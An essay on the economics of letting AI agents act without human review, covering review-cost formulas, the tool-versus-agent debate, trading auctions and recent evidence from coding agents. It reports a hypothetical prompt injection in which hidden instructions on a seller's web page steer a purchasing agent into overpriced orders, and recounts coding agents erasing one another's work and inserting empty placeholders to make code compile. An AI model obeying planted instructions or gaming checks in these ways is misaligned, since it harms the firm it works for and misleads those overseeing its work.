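A firm can also review some of a system's actions and let the rest through. The best proportion depends on how mistakes spread. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine an AI agent that orders supplies for a factory. One seller's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's offers as unavailable. The agent follows them and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before anyone looks at the monthly figures. Reviewing the first few orders might have prevented the rest.

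Their formula gives the average cost per action when a share a of the actions goes unreviewed:

cost = c(1 − a) + Ha(1 + ba)

Here c is the cost of reviewing one action, H is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and b measures how much mistakes spread through other unreviewed actions. If mistakes don't spread, b is zero, and the firm should review everything when H is greater than c and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, each additional unreviewed action raises the expected harm of the others. The cost is lowest when

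a = (c − H) ÷ (2bH)

as long as that lies between 0 and 1. With reviews at $10 each and b at 1.5, the results are:

| Harm per unreviewed action (H) | Best share to leave unreviewed | Cost at the best share | Cost if nobody reviews anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $3 | 78% | $7.28 | $7.50 |
| $8 | 8% | $9.92 | $20.00 |
| $12 | 0% | $10.00 | $30.00 |

Reviewing everything costs $10 per action in each case. Darapaneni and colleagues' formula implies that full autonomy sometimes pays even when mistakes spread, although they write that it doesn't. With b at 1.5, the firm should review nothing if the harm is less than a quarter of the cost of a review.

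In the table, giving up review entirely costs a firm only 22 cents more per action than the best policy when the harm is $3, but twice as much as the best policy when the harm is $8. A firm that isn't sure which figure applies therefore has good reason to review most actions until it finds out.

Finding out may be difficult because, Darapaneni and colleagues say, nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action, or how far mistakes spread, in a real deployment. They also assume in their formula that reviews are perfect and all actions are equally risky. If a firm can spot riskier actions in advance, it should do better by reviewing those, as trading firms do with soft blocks on unusual orders.

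### Automation gets cheaper faster than checking

All of these calculations depend on what checking costs compared with everything else, and that may be changing. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating a task is falling exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to learn whether a decision was right. They divide work into four zones:

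| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As agents take on longer and more important tasks, more work moves into the "runaway risk" zone, where an AI can do a task for almost nothing but checking whether it did the task well costs more than anyone can afford.

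In that zone, according to Catalini and colleagues, it becomes "privately rational" for firms to deploy work they haven't verified. An invented example shows why. An AI does a task for $1, and a proper check costs $60. The AI makes a serious mistake 2% of the time, which costs the firm $2,000 and its customers another $3,000. The check would save the firm an average of

0.02 × $2,000 = $40

so the firm skips it. Counting the customers' losses, the check would have prevented $100 of harm for $60. If the law made the firm pay for its customers' losses, the firm would check. Catalini and colleagues accordingly recommend liability rules that make firms bear such risks.

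If the AI becomes cheaper to run, this comparison doesn't change for any single task, because the check still costs $60 and saves the firm $40 whether the AI costs $1 or ten cents. But cheaper AI makes many more tasks worth automating, while the number of people who can check them stays about the same. If a team can review 80 results a day and the AI's daily output rises from 80 to 800, the team can check only a tenth of them.

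Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work when they are young, and firms are automating that work. Senior experts also help turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them. Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI to check another may create false confidence, because the two may share the same blind spots.

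The argument is weaker where machines can check the work without relying on another AI's judgement, as with JPL's virtual rover or brokers' automatic limits on orders. These checks get cheaper as computing gets cheaper, but somebody has to specify in advance what counts as a mistake. That is easy for a credit limit and much harder for an instruction to manage shares "prudently".

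## Does competition force autonomy on everyone?

A firm may find that checking its software's work is worth the expense and still stop checking, because a rival that doesn't check can charge less or deliver sooner. If this pressure is strong enough, AI that acts may replace AI that only gives advice. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have argued about this for more than a decade, mostly before anyone could buy an AI agent.

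### A map that doesn't drive

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that wanted to make superhuman AI safe. He thought the institute had overlooked tool AI as an easier option. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can ask for a different route or ignore them all.

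Karnofsky described tool AI and agent AI as two-step programs that first calculate which action would most increase some measure, such as the chance of arriving on time. A tool then reports that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can usually separate the two steps and leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky believed that even an AI with general human-level ability could work as a tool, and that it would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

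Some objected that a tool may need to collect data to answer well, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could propose what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing the kinds of proposal that had proved reliable. Others told him that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore safety research too, so security measures were needed to stop people from launching such systems. That is a reasonable reply to the institute, but it doesn't explain how a careful firm would keep its customers.

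Because the steps are separate, it is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described doing this routinely. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. The motive was to be interrupted less, not to keep up with a competitor. The administrator learned to do this safely only after many errors.

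### Do users want advice or results?

The independent researcher known as Gwern argues in an influential reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents will be more intelligent than tools and worth more to their users.

The economic half of the argument starts from the claim that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, preferably without driving, and a trader would rather have the profit than advice about a share to hold for a few microseconds. Keeping a person in the loop also costs money and, by Amdahl's law, limits how fast the work can go.

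Gwern's most detailed example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and they still improved the results. From around 2007, human mistakes, even mouse slips, increasingly decided games. People now mainly prepare openings in advance.

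Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing the person, because every game produces a clear result and a bad move harms nobody. Gwern also doubts that airline pilots make flying safer, since human error causes most accidents. But accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevent, so they can't show whether pilots make flying safer overall.

The claim about what users want is also too general. A person may not care which route they take home, but they probably want to choose where they live. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there".

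### Does acting make an AI more intelligent?

Gwern also argues that an AI learns and reasons better if it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. Suppose an AI has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, above which a machine part fails. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to find the answer to within a degree. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can start in the middle and halve the range every time, which takes 10 tests because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, finding the answer to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε random tests, but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones.

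Gwern finds similar gains at every stage of building an AI. A program can focus on the most informative part of a picture, spend longer on hard questions, choose its training examples, or search for a better design for itself. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

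These examples are good evidence that choosing helps an AI learn, but few of them require autonomy as engineers use the word. A person could easily approve all 10 temperature tests. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and the finished program could have suggested moves to a human player. Gwern also cites YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch to one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. One of the new system's developers called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, but viewers still chose what to watch.

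The argument is stronger when an AI has to learn by acting in the physical world. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so it has to try its best guess, learn from the result and try again. If it needs 10,000 attempts and a person takes ten seconds to approve each, the approvals take about 28 hours. Engineers would do better to put the arm in an enclosure where it can't hurt anyone and let it practise. Once trained, the arm could still wait for approval when it is used outside the enclosure.

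Gwern questions whether Google Maps is a tool and calls it a "secret agent", because Google presumably runs constant experiments to increase its use, and drivers who follow its directions change the traffic that later directions depend on. Drivers can still refuse any turn, but those who follow the directions blindly provide little oversight.

### Can an agent always do what a tool does?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except give advice. Its options therefore include all of the tool's, so

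best result from advice and actions ≥ best result from advice alone

This is true of the best possible agent, but a firm has to use the agent its developers managed to train. Gwern's two conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and that it looks far enough ahead for its early experiments to pay off.

An invented example shows how much depends on the training. An AI adviser earns a firm $10 per task. As an agent, it earns $3 more on 95% of tasks by acting immediately, but loses $100 on the other 5% because it acts when it should have asked. The average is

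$10 + 0.95 × $3 − 0.05 × $100 = $7.85

An agent that recognised the bad cases and gave advice in them instead of acting would average $12.85. The agent beats the adviser only if it makes the expensive mistake on fewer than about 2.9% of tasks. Such mistakes are rare, so the agent has few chances to learn from them unless its developers can simulate them.

The proof also covers only the results used to score the agent. If its mistakes hurt people outside the firm, an agent can score better than a tool and still do more harm. The ability to act is itself a risk, too. Hidden instructions like those that misdirected the factory's purchasing agent in the earlier example could at worst make an adviser give bad advice, which its user may reject. A firm can stop an adviser from spending its money by denying it access to the bank account, but if it gives an agent that access, it has to find out whether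 the agent will hold back when it should.

Tools carry some of the same risks. Gwern points out that people check advice less as they come to trust it, and that a summary may leave out a plan's most important drawback.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler gives a different reason to doubt that competition leads to all-purpose agents. He imagines "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. Customers pay for the job, and no single job needs every ability, so an agent that has them all and pursues broad goals of its own would add little that customers value. Developers can also test separate services, replace them, and use some to criticise the work of others.

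The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an economy has far too many tasks, and that they change too quickly, for anyone to build special software for each. Drexler answers that one of the AI services would be developing new services. In medical research, for example, different systems could propose experiments, analyse data and compare funding bids. People would still oversee funding and clinical trials, partly because the law requires it of every competitor.

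Some of Drexler's services, including the one that drives the car, act without approval. He therefore argues for giving them limited tasks, whereas Karnofsky wanted a person to take every action. Drexler largely agrees with Gwern about trading. He expects competition to lead people to give software the "tactical" decisions in which speed matters, such as those in guiding missiles and trading shares.

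He thinks strategic decisions are different because they are less urgent and the stakes are higher. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader gives up little by choosing among them. Even a leader in a hurry could pick from a good list. People can also approve a fast response in advance, as American nuclear planners have done for decades.

This holds only if the leader can judge the options. Someone who picks from a list on instinct keeps the formal authority, but much of the decision is made in choosing what to list. Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategic one. Knight Capital's router sent only small orders, but within 45 minutes it had committed the firm to billions of dollars of shares. Drexler himself sees no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents. He expects people to build general agents unless someone prevents it,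 because so many want to. He argues that firms and armies don't need such agents to compete, which is easier to defend than a forecast that nobody will build them.

### How large is the prize?

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", an AI agent can do the work of at least one average person, and firms can get more agents by buying more computing power. The two economies produce

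Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α, which sets the importance of capital, is 0.35. If an economy with 100 million workers adds 50 million agents that each do the work of two people, its labour doubles and its output rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57%, before any increase in capital or technology. Agents also do research, which makes technology improve faster.

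Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Growth averaged 2.0% a year with tools and 5.8% with agents, compared with 1.8% without either. By 2045, Agent World's output averaged about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a minority of simulations with explosive growth pulled up that average. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%, and 20 years at that rate would make its output only about 1.65 times Tool World's. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

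Sytsma acknowledges that the gap follows largely from the assumptions. The size of the human population limits Tool World by definition, and agents remove that limit. Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, that they can fully replace human workers, and that economies adjust without disruption. Even so, Tool World would be the better choice if its other benefits, such as greater safety, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025. Sytsma considers that a fairly low threshold if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe.

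The model includes no rival countries, so while it estimates how tempting agents might be, it can't show whether one country's choice would force another to follow.

### When both firms would rather hold back

A simple game shows how competition could force a firm to let its software act without human approval. Two firms each earn £10 million a year and have a person approve their software's decisions. A firm that drops approval while its rival keeps it takes £6 million of the rival's profit by being faster, but loses £3 million a year to extra mistakes and faster equipment. The table gives the firm's profit first and the rival's second, in millions of pounds.

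| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps approval** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **Firm drops approval** | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns £3 million more by dropping approval. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop it and earn £7 million instead of £10 million.

Let g be the profit a firm takes from a rival that keeps approval, and c the net cost of dropping it. The outcome depends on how they compare:

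- If c is greater than g, neither firm drops approval.
- If c is positive but smaller than g, both drop it and both lose.
- If c is negative, because the approver costs more than the mistakes, both drop it and both gain. They would have done so without a rival.

Competition forces autonomy on firms that don't want it only in the middle case. A regulator could change the result by fining firms more than £3 million for dropping the approval step, which raises c, or by making speed less profitable, which lowers g. The firms might also keep the approval step voluntarily if each could see what the other was doing and respond, but the step is hard to observe from outside.

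If both firms drop approval and cut their prices, customers may gain more than the firms lose.

### Taking the profit out of speed

High-speed trading resembles the middle case. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved first, a fast trader could profit from the gap between them. Firms spent heavily on speed to compete for these profits. The typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

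The three economists blamed the exchanges' rule of handling orders one at a time, in order of arrival. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

In the London race described earlier, the first rival to reach the market maker's outdated offer gained £2. In a batch auction, the market maker can cancel at any time before the interval ends. If it fails to, the rivals have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards the shares' new value and leaves little profit for anyone. Being 10 microseconds faster helps only if the news comes just before the interval closes, which happens about once in

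100,000 ÷ 10 = 10,000 intervals.

Holding auctions every tenth of a second would remove most of the reward for tiny advantages in speed, but it wouldn't return trading decisions to people, because a person needs about twice that long to press a button. Exchanges would have to wait many seconds between auctions for a trader to approve each order, and even then firms would use software for most trades because it is cheaper.

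Exchanges have adopted similar auctions, but only alongside ordinary trading. The exchange operator Cboe launched "periodic auctions" in Europe in 2015 and in the United States in 2022, according to its *How Periodic Auctions Enhance Trading in Europe and the U.S.* (2023). Cboe's European president says in The TRADE's *Periodic auctions 2.0* that such auctions grew in one year from the equivalent of 5.3% to 6.5% of continuous trading in Europe. The American auctions last 100 milliseconds, while continuous trading carries on, according to Markets Media's *Cboe Periodic Auctions Go Global*.

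Cboe had aims other than ending the race for speed. In the United States, it wanted to help investors trade large blocks of shares and to improve the market in rarely traded ones. The TRADE reports that demand for the auctions in Europe came partly from new EU rules that restricted other ways of trading without moving the price. Markets Media reports that ESMA later asked for evidence on the auctions after complaints that traders might be using them to get around limits in those rules. Market rules can therefore change how firms trade, though not always as regulators intend.

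The results look encouraging but prove little. In Cboe's American data for December 2024 to May 2025, traders did about $16 better per $100,000 in the second after an auction than in the second after an ordinary trade at a published price, as one would expect if auctions protect slower traders from faster ones. But Cboe sells the service, and the traders who choose auctions may differ from those who don't. The figures also can't show what would happen if auctions replaced continuous trading, because fast firms can still race in the ordinary market alongside the auctions.

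### What has happened since 2023

Like Karnofsky's tools, the first popular chatbots answered questions and left people to act. Since 2023 developers have connected similar models to web browsers, programming tools and users' accounts. This supports Gwern's prediction that people would want agents, and it shows how easily developers can add the second step, acting on the answers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that warns about advanced AI, also says developers are making AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

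The evidence on whether autonomy makes systems more intelligent is mixed. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text people had already written, without choosing any experiments. Gwern noted that GPT-3, an early language model, had learned to imitate agents that way. Developers now also train models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, which is closer to what Gwern expected.

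Tools that leave the final decision to people have survived so far. JPL's engineers reviewed and edited Claude's routes on Mars, and hedge funds let agents do research while people decide where to invest. This resembles Drexler's division between tactics and strategy, but it may not last if agents get better at strategy and their proposals become harder for people to judge.

It is also unclear how much agents have spread because of competition and how much because they save time and money. A rule requiring every firm in a market to restore human approval would help separate the two causes. Firms would probably welcome the rule if they had dropped approval only to keep up with rivals, and oppose it, even though it applied to everyone, if they had done so to save time or money.

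## Which of these reasons hold for AI agents?

Labour cost is the strongest reason to let AI agents work without approval, and competition adds to it. Speed and distance, which are so important in share trading and on Mars, matter much less for agents because few of their jobs have deadlines that a person couldn't meet. Most of the evidence comes from programming, the first field to use agents on a large scale.

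### How much autonomy do people grant?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. One covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic sees these calls one at a time and can't reliably tell which belong to the same job.

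In Claude Code, a turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, as many new users joined. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent more, or tried more ambitious jobs.

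By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Some of the difference may arise because people who like leaving an agent alone are probably more likely to reach 750 sessions.

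Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8% of the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About half of the calls were for software engineering. Claude classified the calls, and when staff checked its work, they found that it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. The sample also gives extra weight to programming agents, which make many small edits.

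People were less involved in harder work. They were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Difficult work has more steps, and approving them all takes longer.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the important decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change. The pension fund in the earlier example divided the work similarly when it chose to buy IBM shares and left the timing to a program.

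Each instruction in these sessions led to about ten actions on average, and occasionally more than 100. Users who seemed to be novices at the task got about five actions per instruction and experts got about 12, presumably because experts can describe a larger piece of work at once. The study left out agents that run without a user taking part, which account for a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much agents do alone.

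Firms that build agents for their staff and customers have been more cautious. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or on trial. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had set the sequence of steps in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

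The survey also asked why people had built their agents. Among respondents, 80% cited increased productivity, 72% cited saving hours of human work, and only 12% cited reducing risk. The researchers found many of their respondents through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks, and finished collecting answers in October 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so firms may now let their agents take more steps.

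### Speed and distance

Suppose an agent needs 45 seconds to carry out ten actions, and a person takes ten seconds to approve each one. The job now takes

45 + 10 × 10 = 145 seconds,

more than three times as long. In share trading, a delay like that would make the work worthless. But a corrected program or a summary of a contract is usually worth just as much two minutes later, because no rival's machine is trying to deliver it first.

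Two-thirds of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey could take minutes or longer to respond. Teams said their agents were still about ten times as fast as the people who had done the work before. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses, and two of those five had built agents that talk to people. Callers would hang up if a supervisor had to approve every sentence of a telephone call, so latency is a good reason for autonomy there, as it is in trading, although the agent has far more time to respond than a trading algorithm does.

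In most other jobs, the approvals waste the person's time more than the agent's. In the example, somebody has to spend the 100 extra seconds sitting and clicking, so speed matters because it reduces labour costs.

Distance applies only loosely to AI agents. A developer might give an agent a long job at six in the evening and go home. If the agent stops ten minutes later to ask whether it may install a piece of software, it could wait until nine the next morning for an answer, much as a rover waits for the next day's commands. But the developer could answer by phone, or approve that kind of installation before leaving. Perseverance's operators can approve actions in advance too, but they can't answer the rover right away. Some of the firms that Pan and colleagues interviewed run their agents in hourly or overnight batches, mostly because nobody needs the results sooner.

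### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes automatically. In May 2026, Sumner used a team of Claude agents to translate all of Bun from Zig to Rust.

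Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that AI agents translated the original 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If each engineer cost $200,000 a year, the total would have been $600,000, so the agents cost a little over a quarter as much, not counting Sumner's own time.

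The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. Agents then translated all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong.
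4. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents fixed them.
5. The agents kept correcting the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six combinations of operating system and processor.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. They saved their work in 6,502 separate changes, which programmers call commits, including 695 in the busiest hour. If Sumner had spent five minutes approving each commit, that would have taken

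6,502 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 542 hours,

or more than 13 working weeks. Requiring approval at every step would have removed most of the benefit.

Sumner still supervised the agents for most of the 11 days, but corrected the process instead of individual changes. Early on, agents sharing the same files used commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours.

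Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a model that the company had not yet released. The comparison with three engineers is also partly hypothetical, because the team would never have stopped all other work for a year. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to stay with Zig and keep fixing the bugs one by one. The project is therefore a good example of scale as a reason for autonomy, because the agents did work that nobody would have paid people to do.

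Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, lists similar large rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord and GitHub, and argues that AI has changed the economics of software. For decades, experienced programmers had warned against rewriting a working program from scratch. GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the company couldn't have afforded this project before agents.

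GitHub kept more human review than Bun did. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and went through 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can inspect before they join the main program. The requests averaged over 6,000 lines each. An engineer checking 400 lines an hour would need about two working days for each one, so the reviewers presumably relied heavily on automated tests.

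According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), headlines credited the project to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Engineer's Codex reports that one engineer did drive most of it, but with a team's support, and the $120,000 excludes wages. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

People can also save a lot of labour while keeping much closer control. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) translated part of the Ladybird web browser into Rust, about 25,000 lines, in two weeks instead of several months. The developer chose what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small instructions. The Bun project covered more than 20 times as many lines per day. Sumner also had a newer model and far more agents, so autonomy wasn't the only difference, but nobody could have steered 64 agents that closely.

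These were all translations of existing programs. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a new program. Three engineers directed agents that wrote about a million lines of code in five months, and together they completed roughly 1,500 pull requests. OpenAI sells the agents it used, so this is again a developer's account of its own product.

### From more code to more software

A million lines of code have no value in themselves, and companies tend to publicise their successful projects, so studies of many developers give a better idea of the usual gain.

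In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by completed pull requests per engineer. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal after ten months.

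AI accounted for only part of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. They estimated that AI raised output by about 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two other statistical methods gave smaller average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows as developers gain experience.

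The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request became larger. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company was unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on its use, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on what other firms should expect. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer who submitted code, which is still small compared with a programmer's salary.

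The same reviewers had to check the extra code, so each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share reviewed by a person still fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company had asked for more output, but it had too few people to check everything, so it ended up granting more autonomy as well.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, from the first line of code to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three kinds of tool together: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work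 alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task alone.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing the code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At zero, neither could make up for a shortage of the other, so at 0.25 they can do so only slightly.

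A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Let A be the amount of AI output at one stage and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles A while people work no more than before, output rises by about 21%. Even if A becomes infinite, output can't rise by more than 26%. If the first stage's output goes to a second stage that works the same way, the 21% gain shrinks to about 9%.

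As with Amdahl's law, this gives firms a reason to remove people from the later stages too. Whether that would help depends on what is in short supply. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. Developers were publishing more new products in most of them, but total use of new products in their first three months had not risen. Either many of the additional apps were poor or customers hadn't found them yet, and removing a reviewer would solve neither problem.

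The study is limited because it follows people who chose to adopt AI, although the researchers checked that the adopters' output had not already been rising faster than that of the matched developers. It also can't measure code quality directly, and it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

### Do agents make fewer mistakes than people?

The Air Force could compare the F-16's crashes before and after it installed Auto GCAS, but most firms that use agents have no such comparison. Only 39% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey had been tested against existing software or people doing the same work, and a quarter of the teams said no meaningful comparison existed.

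The evidence from programming is mixed. At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, and it doesn't show that quality improved. The new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version, but much of that improvement comes from Rust's automatic handling of memory. The agents also introduced at least 19 new faults, which the team has since fixed.

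One of those faults came from a line that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. The line checked that part of the program was working, but the check also included a step the program needed. Zig ran the check in every version of the program, while Rust ran it only in test versions, so the feature worked in testing and broke in the version released to users. The reviewing agents missed this. A human translator might well have missed it too, but nobody ran the same project with people to find out.

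The case for autonomy is stronger on tasks with answers that a computer can check. The AI evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Such tasks are only part of most jobs, and code that passes every test can still be hard to maintain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' scores drop substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

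### Long tasks and frequent help

METR measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR estimated in November that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on its new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This seems at first to contradict the claim that agents can do more than three days' work alone.

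In METR's tests, half of the attempts at the longest tasks fail. A firm can accept that failure rate if a test identifies the failures, as when a chain of steps ends with one easy check. Otherwise somebody has to find out which half of the work is wrong. METR also gives the models well-defined tasks, whereas a programmer at Google may have to decide what the task is. DeepMind's figure doesn't show how much help people gave. Somebody who wrote one sentence of advice and somebody who rewrote half the code would presumably both count as having helped.

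People may also be restricting agents more than they need to. Anthropic argued in February that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. At the time, METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the time horizon is based on how long a task would take a person, while turn length is how long the agent ran. An agent that did five hours of human work in 20 minutes would have used all of its ability without producing a long turn.

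Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. More autonomy coincided with better results for them, though staff who build the product may be unusually good at using it.

### Competition

Companies are pressing their employees to use AI. Shopify has made using it effectively a "fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, as He and colleagues report. An executive who believes rivals are doubling their output has good reason to set a target like the one at the company those researchers studied.

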